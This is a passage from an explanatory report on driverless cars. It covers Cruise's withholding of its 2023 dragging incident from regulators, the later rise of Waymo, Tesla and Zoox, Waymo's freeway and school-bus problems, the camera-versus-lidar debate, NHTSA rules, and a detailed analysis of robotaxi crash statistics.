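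### What Cruise showed the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager messaged colleagues that the car had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed any regulator that day. Notes from a meeting to prepare to brief the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, described the movement as the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise's staff nevertheless planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and wait for questions.

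| Agency | What happened on 3 October | Full video received |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Cruise played the video over a poor connection; nobody raised the dragging | Did not request it |
| NHTSA | The video froze or stopped early; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Same afternoon |
| DMV and Highway Patrol | The two sides dispute which video Cruise played; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
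| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, up to six times; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | Saw it in the meeting |
| CPUC | Cruise described the accident by phone without the dragging; the two sides dispute whether it offered the video | 19 October |

According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown to the department on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the later movement from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered playing the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. When the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, Cruise showed it a longer recording from six, without the low front views that showed the dragging most clearly. The DMV insisted on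 the 45-second version and got it that day. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video on 3 October, but called the dispute beside the point because Cruise never told the DMV that the car had dragged the woman.

Cruise was less open with the press. Its staff showed reporters a video that ended at the impact and told them that the car had stopped immediately. They continued into the afternoon, hours after senior managers had learned otherwise and decided not to correct the story. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Cruise had left them largely to a paralegal, who said he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first. The third, in November, included it after GM pressed for it.

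On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but let it continue testing with safety drivers, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). It ruled that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Because the department objected to the car's behaviour as well as Cruise's silence, a frank briefing might not have saved the permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere within days. Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

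### Why Cruise closed and Waymo grew

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. That last finding deserves caution because the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Some interviewees also recalled that colleagues had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

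The two companies had also expanded differently. Waymo spent three years on driverless testing and limited rides in quiet suburbs before opening them to the public, and did not run driverless cars in San Francisco until 2022. Cruise began running them there at night in 2021. By 2023 it was also working in Phoenix and Austin and exploring Nashville, Japan and Dubai. Cruise had a written plan for handling serious accidents, but employees acknowledged to Quinn Emanuel that they had not fully followed it after the collision. The review describes more than 200 people passing through an online "war room" with nobody in overall charge, and Cruise disbanded its crisis team within a day.

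This makes management a plausible explanation for the difference, but nobody has published a comparable outside review of Waymo, and none of its cars had been in an accident like Cruise's. San Francisco's records of blocked streets favoured Waymo, but without mileage figures they couldn't prove that it drove better.

Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers in 2024, but on 10 December GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money that expansion would still take. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. It said it would move the work into driver aids, as Ford had done after closing Argo. Alphabet, by contrast, had led a $5.6 billion investment in Waymo that October.

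Waymo had meanwhile kept expanding. On 1 March 2024 CPUC (2024) allowed it to charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles and on the San Francisco Peninsula. In November Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to everyone, a month before GM gave up on Cruise.

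## Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

When GM gave up on Cruise in December 2024, Waymo was the only company selling driverless rides to the American public. It now has competitors, but none in the United States is nearly as large. In November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Waymo's service spread quickly. In late 2025 CBS News listed San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta as the cities it served. By November 2026 it was also in Miami, Dallas, Denver and Las Vegas, among others, and on 14 October it had opened to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo's *From the road*, 2026). Counts of the places it serves differ. On 17 November *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave the company's own figure of 13 operating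 areas, and a day later *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) counted 15 metropolitan areas. Neither article defined its term. The gap may come from treating neighbouring cities as one area, or from leaving out places where only invited riders can book.

California's DMV approved a much larger operating area for Waymo on 21 November 2025, but the company also had to update its passenger permit. It applied in January 2026, and the CPUC approved the request on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026).

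Five days later Waymo opened its new van, the Ojai, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). In its filing, Waymo said the van had previously been called the Zeekr, after the Chinese carmaker that builds its body. The van joins the Jaguar cars that make up most of the fleet. It has a steering wheel and pedals, so it needs no special permission from the federal government.

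### Tesla

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. An employee in the front passenger seat could stop the car, a weaker safeguard than a safety driver behind the wheel. In January 2026 Tesla began giving a few rides with no employee aboard. On 20 August Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, concluded that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running that way. Outsiders had to infer this because Tesla publishes little about its operations.

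On 3 September Tesla began selling rides in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. By early December it was operating in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to start service in Miami on 10 December. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do.

Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. It did not separate miles with a monitor in the car from miles without one, or say whether the total included testing before paid rides began. A mile with a monitor shows only that the software and the person together avoided trouble. Waymo's total, more than 270 million miles by June 2026, counts only miles with nobody at the wheel.

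The size of Tesla's fleet is uncertain too. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on sightings by the public and published data, lists more than 1,300 vehicles. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Elon Musk in 2025 includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation.

### Zoox, the Chinese companies and trucks

Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed its vehicle as a taxi from the start. Four passengers sit facing each other, and the vehicle drives equally well in either direction and has no place for a driver. Zoox gave free rides until federal regulators allowed it to charge, and it began paid service in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026. It had 105 vehicles that month, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), and Nevada has since allowed it to expand to 1,000. On 16 November Uber added Zoox to its Las Vegas app, though customers get a Zoox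 only if the app assigns them one (Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas*, 2026).

Zoox is at an earlier stage elsewhere. It offers free rides in San Francisco, drives in Atlanta without public passengers, and began carrying employees in Santa Monica in November, according to *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026). It expects to charge for rides in Los Angeles in 2027.

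Baidu is the closest rival to Waymo in scale. It reported 3.1 million driverless rides on its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in the third quarter of 2025 and a peak of 250,000 in one week that October. Apollo Go runs mainly in Chinese cities, with Wuhan the best known, and has expanded to the Gulf. Two other Chinese companies were smaller. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have 3,000 by the end of 2026, while WeRide had about 750 and had begun driverless service in Abu Dhabi. The companies reported all these numbers about a year ago, so the current totals are probably higher.

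Driverless trucks are much further behind than robotaxis. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks the trucks' manufacturer asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat, and Aurora did, although that person was not there to drive. By October 2025 its trucks had driven themselves 100,000 miles, about as far as one long-distance driver goes in a year. Kodiak, another American company, runs a handful of driverless trucks on private roads in the oilfields of west Texas.

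California, where organised labour has fought driverless trucks, had banned heavy ones. New rules end the ban, but companies must still test before they can carry freight there without a driver (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

### The freeway halts

Until November 2025, Waymo carried passengers only on ordinary streets, which made trips across a metropolitan area slow. That month it began taking riders on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, the first public driverless freeway service in the United States. It later added Miami and Austin.

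In the spring of 2026, Waymo cars drove into stretches of freeway closed for construction. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, cited 13 such cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May alone, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide in May, recalled thousands of cars in June to change their software, and began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

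The change did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

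On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation or testing on the state's freeways. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo stopped freeway rides in every other state the same day, but the news came out only on 17 November. The company still tests on freeways with people behind the wheel, and stresses that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. The cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that experts were asking why freeways, supposedly the easiest roads, had turned out to be the hardest.

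Freeways are easy for self-driving cars only while nothing unusual happens. They have no crossings or traffic lights and few pedestrians. But a closure for construction moves the lanes, so the stored map is wrong there, and the software has to work out the new layout from cones, signs and the behaviour of other drivers. Sebastian Thrun and Sergey Brin had both named construction zones as a weakness years earlier.

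The same mistake is more dangerous at higher speed. A car decelerating at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres from 25 miles an hour but needs 60 metres from 65. On a city street, a robotaxi that cannot work out what to do can stop and wait for help, though it may block a lane. Stopping in a live freeway lane risks a crash from behind, which is a strong reason to keep the car moving.

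The three cars on Route 101 also show how a fleet differs from human drivers. A person who misreads a row of cones usually makes that mistake alone, while cars with the same software are likely to repeat it until engineers correct it. But a good correction reaches every car at once. Waymo's June correction was evidently not good enough, and the DMV's condition requires the company to prove that the next one works.

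### School buses and recalls

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and in October NHTSA opened an investigation. By 20 November, the Austin school district's bus cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year. At least five happened after Waymo updated its software to prevent them. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

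In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars over the fault. Under American law, a recall is a public notice of a safety defect together with a free repair. For a robotaxi the repair is usually a software update sent to the whole fleet, so the cars stay in service. Waymo had issued a similar recall of 1,212 cars in May 2025, after low-speed collisions with gates and chains.

The passes in Austin continued, and in January 2026 the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened its own inquiry. Its preliminary findings include a case in which the car correctly stopped for the bus and its software sent remote assistance a question about whether the bus's signals were on. A staff member wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

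Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally too. A yearly one-day survey by American school transport officials has counted tens of thousands of cases, so Waymo's 19 in a few months may not be a high rate for the miles it drove in Austin. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell. It is more worrying that the violations continued after the fix, as the construction incidents later did. Stopped school buses are also common, and licence applicants have to learn the simple rule for them, so it's hard to count these failures as part of the rare-event problem.

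### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, while Waymo, Zoox and Baidu combine cameras with radar and lidar. Waymo's newest sensor design, used on the Ojai, has 13 cameras and 4 lidars, compared with 29 cameras and 5 lidars on its Jaguars. Both have 6 radars.

Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and Tesla began to drop radar from its new cars in 2021. The argument for relying on cameras is that people drive almost entirely by sight, on roads with signs and signals designed for human eyes, so the images must contain enough information and the remaining work is to interpret them. Cameras are also cheap. Customers' Teslas have much the same cameras as the robotaxis, so the company can learn from far more matching data than a taxi fleet could collect.

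A camera records the direction light comes from but not the distance it has travelled. A person 1.7 metres tall at 100 metres makes an image of the same height as a person 1.5 metres tall at 88 metres. Software can estimate the distance from where the feet meet the road and how the image changes between frames, and modern neural networks do this well, but lidar measures it to within a few centimetres. Lidar also supplies its own light, so darkness and a low sun affect it much less than they affect a camera, and radar works through fog and dust. Both have become cheaper since Google paid $75,000 for a lidar, and Chinese carmakers now fit lidar units that cost a few hundred dollars.

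A second kind of sensor helps most when it fails at different times from the first. In a hypothetical case, cameras miss one hazard in 10,000. If lidar missed a tenth of those hazards, the two together would miss one in 100,000. If lidar failed just as rarely as cameras and its failures were unrelated to theirs, the two would miss one in 100 million. Real sensors fall somewhere between these two cases, since heavy rain hampers both.

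Musk replies that sensors disagree, and that a car that has to choose between them is less safe. This is a real problem, because software that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle brakes for the false alarms of both. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe was meant to prevent needless braking. But software can weight each sensor by its reliability, as Google's early cars did to find their position, and so rely less on a camera facing the sun.

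The record gives limited support to either side of the debate over lidar. Several of the best-documented failures involved cars with a full set of sensors. Uber's car in Tempe tracked Elaine Herzberg but misclassified her. Waymo's troubles in 2026 with cones, stop arms and police cars were probably also failures of interpretation that more lidar would not have fixed, since cameras can see all three.

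Other evidence counts against relying on cameras alone. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's driver aid, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another sensor should help in those conditions. Human drivers were supposed to be supervising those cars, so the crashes don't directly measure the robotaxi's safety. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes a later investigation into whether the same system obeys traffic signals, signs and lane markings. That investigation is less relevant to this dispute, because every company uses cameras to read a traffic light's colour.

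Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) told NHTSA in June that Tesla's safety statistics for Full Self-Driving appeared misleading and incomplete.

Comparing Waymo's fleet with Tesla's does not isolate the effect of their sensors. Waymo has driven many more driverless miles, but it also has detailed maps, years more experience and a different way of expanding into new cities. Tesla has shown that cameras are enough to run a small driverless service, but not yet that they are enough for a safe one at Waymo's scale. Until Tesla publishes its driverless miles and crashes separately, extra sensors look like the better choice, particularly at night and in bad visibility. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that expanding robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. If he is right, matching human eyesight would be too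 low a target.

### Cars without steering wheels

No federal rule settles the sensor dispute, because no federal standard covers how well a car drives itself. NHTSA noted the lack of such a standard in July 2026 when it ruled on Zoox's vehicle, and it is funding a three-year, $5 million project to develop the first ones. Current federal rules cover the vehicle and its equipment, and many assume a human driver.

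Carmakers in the United States certify that their own cars meet every applicable standard. They don't need approval before selling them, though NHTSA may check afterwards. A company whose vehicle cannot meet a standard may ask for a temporary exemption, which still covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2024, GM stopped work on the Origin, a Cruise vehicle with no manual controls, partly because of uncertainty over these rules, according to TTNews.

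In 2022 Zoox certified that its vehicle met federal safety standards. NHTSA questioned this, and after a standoff of about two years Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In August 2025 NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate the vehicles, and on 31 July 2026 it granted a two-year commercial exemption from parts of eight standards. The exemption's conditions let NHTSA expand Zoox's operations in steps as the technology matures.

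NHTSA is also rewriting the standards themselves. The table compares the exemption in NHTSA's notice (2026) with the changes in its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

| Standard | Subject | Zoox exempt from parts of it | Change for driverless vehicles, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and displays | No | Planned |
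| 102 | Display of the gear position | No | Proposed in March |
| 103, 104 | Defrosting and wipers | Yes | Proposed in March |
| 108 | Lights | Yes | Planned |
| 110 | Tyre information | No | Proposed in April |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear view | Yes | Planned |
| 126 | Electronic stability control | No | Planned |
| 135 | Brakes, including the pedal | Yes | Proposed in June |
| 201, 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash | Yes | Planned, for sun visors and warning labels |
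| 205 | Window glass | Yes | None listed |

The brake proposal would drop the pedal requirement only for vehicles that a person can never drive. A car that can either drive itself or be driven by a person would have to keep all its controls. NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal, for *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, that the standards have never required an accelerator pedal. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that requiring manual controls in a car that nobody will drive "doesn't make any sense".

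Tesla instead certified the Cybercab as compliant with the existing standards, which frees it from the 2,500-vehicle limit. On 3 September, the day the paid rides began, NHTSA opened an investigation of that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver.

That reading has some logic, since a rule about where a driver must find a control makes little sense without a driver. But NHTSA would have little need to propose exempting driverless cars from the brake-pedal rule if the rule did not already cover them. Zoox made much the same argument in 2022 and gave it up. Tesla's better hope is that the rules change before the investigation ends. NHTSA wants to finish its revisions soon, but said when it announced the investigation that the existing standards remain in force until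 then.

Tesla had until 30 October to answer NHTSA's 21 questions under oath. It answered them, but the public version contains no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Tesla has kept expanding the service and aims to deliver the first Cybercabs to private customers by the end of the year.

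## What the crash record shows

Federal standards cover a robotaxi's lights and brakes but not its driving, so the evidence on whether robotaxis drive more safely than people has to come from their crash records. Serious crashes are rare, though, so it takes a great many miles of driving to measure how often they happen.

### How many miles a proof takes

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had deaths at that rate, λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one would be about e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when

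n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drove 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The mileage is 2.996 divided by the human death rate per mile, and the rule of thumb for trials without failures rounds 2.996 to 3. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

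Showing that a fleet is better than people takes far longer, because even a safer fleet will have some deaths. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's. Over n miles the fleet expects λ₁n deaths, and chance typically moves the count up or down by about √(λ₁n). For 95 per cent confidence, the gap between the human and fleet totals must be at least 1.645 times that scatter, which gives

n = λ₁ × (1.645 / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

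For a fleet with 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, this comes to 5 billion miles. Even after driving that far, such a fleet would fail the test half the time by chance. To give it an 80 per cent chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock replaced 1.645 with 2.487, which raised the distance to 11 billion miles. Their figure of 8.8 billion miles is instead the distance a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent. Waymo added about 51 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take about 55 years.

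Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so judging a fleet by them takes about a seventieth of the distance. Kalra and Paddock put it at 3.9 million miles for a fleet with no injuries and 161 million for one with 20 per cent fewer than human drivers. By their formula, an 80 per cent improvement takes about a sixty-fourth as many miles to show as a 20 per cent one, although the formula becomes rough when it predicts few events.

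This helps explain a dispute about the RAND figures. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected to RAND's statistical model and calculated that a fleet in the United States or China would need only millions of miles. Young was testing for near-elimination of fatal crashes, which takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20 per cent improvement. In Sweden, where human drivers already kill few people, the same test would take 1.9 billion miles.

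A reliability researcher raised a different objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. RAND's calculation considers only a car's mileage, but engineers have other reasons for confidence before a car reaches the road, and safe miles add to that confidence. The researcher agreed that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on initial confidence.

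### The federal crash reports

Most of the crash data comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. It requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and some involving Level 2 driver aids. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared robotaxis with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS explains that the order limits such comparisons because companies must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

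Until an amendment took effect in 2025, a robotaxi that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. The damage threshold is now closer to the one for police reports, so counts from before and after the change are not comparable.

Jang (2026) reviewed all 3,773 filings for *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and found other ways the forms can mislead. Removing duplicates, parking lots and cases in which the software was not driving left 2,450 crashes. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for only "none" from 2021 to 2024 finds 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was, because companies collect any car that cannot resume driving, however slight the damage.

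### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo's researchers take their own crashes from the federal reports and build the human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. They count only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower number would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

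The first peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million driverless miles to October 2023. It found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. The same team's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025, enough to separate types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent less common than among human drivers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent, and no type of crash was significantly more common.

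Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo gives. The last column is also calculated, allowing for random variation in Waymo's count but treating the human figure as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% | 79–85% |
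| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where they would have had 404. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, 88 against an expected 169. The Waymo was usually the car in front. Human drivers as a group are in front and behind equally often, since every such crash has one of each. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them.

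Robotaxis could produce that pattern by braking abruptly and causing other drivers to run into them. Jang found no sign of this in the reports. Cars that provoked rear-end crashes should also be in more of them than human drivers are, but Waymo's cars were in about half as many.

Insurance claims provide a check independent of police reports. A liability claim arises when somebody holds the driver responsible, so the number of claims is a rough measure of fault. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare its fleet with human drivers, using more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles of human driving. According to Waymo (2024), the study covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with cars from 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and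 90 per cent. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, so the injury percentages rest on very few cases, and injury claims can take years to settle.

### The fatal crashes

Waymo has now driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but at least two people had died by the end of 2025 in crashes that involved one of its driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. That September, in Tempe, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and a second driver then struck the motorcyclist and fled.

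Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. It had recorded three crashes with serious injury or death by June 2026, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which it had not obtained the police report.

Two deaths in 271 million miles would be 0.7 per 100 million, but with so few events the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.7, and the national rate of 1.09 is well inside it. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler and simulated the company's software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The reduction in serious injuries also makes a lower death rate likely, but neither finding measures deaths directly.

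### Testing the comparison

Critics have questioned almost every part of Waymo's comparison with human drivers, including the use of the average driver as the benchmark. TechSpot pointed out that the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considered that standard far too low. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

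A rough calculation can estimate the most that drunk driving could explain of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of American fatal crashes. Removing 41 per cent of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers leaves 34, and Waymo's three would still be 91 per cent fewer. The real effect of drunk driving is probably smaller, since drunk drivers also hit sober people, as they do Waymos.

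Professional drivers are a harder standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with ride-hail drivers, using all reported crashes. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and Uber's drivers had 15.5. Two research estimates of the local ride-hail rate, made for Cruise, were much higher, at 36.2 and 50.5. Waymo's crash rate was therefore between 9 and 72 per cent lower than that of human drivers, depending on the estimate. Waymo had only about 14 crashes in about a million miles, too few to distinguish its crash rate from that of Uber's drivers. There were enough data to show that Cruise, at about 60 crashes per million miles, was doing much worse than Waymo.

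Waymo's own figures still depend heavily on the choice of benchmark, as a comparison with the IIHS study shows. IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, reviewed 736 crashes reported from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22 per cent that it judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often.

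| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction, Waymo's figures | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase, small sample |

Waymo's injury rate is nearly the same in Phoenix and San Francisco, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's figures therefore show a larger reduction in injury crashes there than in any other city, while IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. The two studies measured different outcomes over different periods, and Streetsblog USA suggested that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure. If people in San Francisco report few minor crashes,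 the recorded human crash rate there is too low. I would trust the overall reduction much more than any city's percentage.

The main result also depends on an adjustment for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that adjustment, its 82 per cent reduction would be 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so any unreported human crashes in those categories would make its cars look worse than they are.

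Empty cars also complicate comparisons with human drivers, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to be hurt. Hubbard (2026) calculated in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider. In Jang's sample of driverless crashes, someone was injured in 44 per cent of those with a passenger in the robotaxi and 14 per cent of those without. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap in severity between robotaxi crashes and human ones.

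Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. The airbag figure, also 82 per cent, is the better reply because it doesn't depend on who was inside. Using Jang's shares to scale up Waymo's injury crashes, as though every car had carried a passenger, lowers the reduction to about 72 per cent. Also dropping the adjustment for unreported crashes lowers it to about 59 per cent.

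The mix of roads is harder to correct for. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads. Waymo's benchmark addresses most of this concern by covering city streets in the same areas, but it relies on yearly average mileage estimates. These can't show whether Waymo's cars drive more than human drivers do late at night, when crashes are more common, or on slower streets, where they are less severe. None of Waymo's main cities gets much snow.

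Waymo employees co-wrote most of this research. The company publishes the crash identifiers, the miles and the benchmark so that others can repeat the work, and IIHS reached a similar result with its own method, though it too had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies also write the crash descriptions in the federal reports. Jang had a language model read those descriptions to decide which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the robot car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. The descriptions evidently present the crashes from the company's side, so researchers are safer using the reports' fixed fields.

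The objection that is hardest to settle came from Bryan Reimer of MIT, who told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo says that splitting the record by software version would leave too few miles for each version, and that it tests every version before release.

Waymo's successive reports partly address his point. They gave the same reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, 82 per cent, at 170 million miles, 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. For the average to stay that steady, the last 100 million miles must have gone about as well, compared with human drivers, as those before. In California, Hubbard counted 201 collisions of any severity in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. This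 makes a general decline in safety unlikely, but an update could still make the cars worse at something too rare to move the average. The 271 million miles also end before August 2026, when Waymo opened the Ojai van, with its new sensors, to all riders.

### Why California could still call the cars a hazard

Waymo's statistics compare driving on city streets and leave out freeways, where it has too few miles, so they are consistent with the "imminent hazard" finding behind California's freeway ban of November 2026. Even a low average crash rate on freeways would not rule out the hazard, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have one dangerous behavior.

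The lack of injuries in the November incidents is weak evidence of safety, for the reason RAND gave. At least 16 Waymo cars are known to have entered freeway construction zones in 2026. If one in a hundred such entries ended with the car hitting a worker, there would still be an 85 per cent chance that none of the 16 did. If a car did hit someone, the reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95 to 93 per cent. A regulator who relied on the average would not see the problem until several people had been badly hurt.

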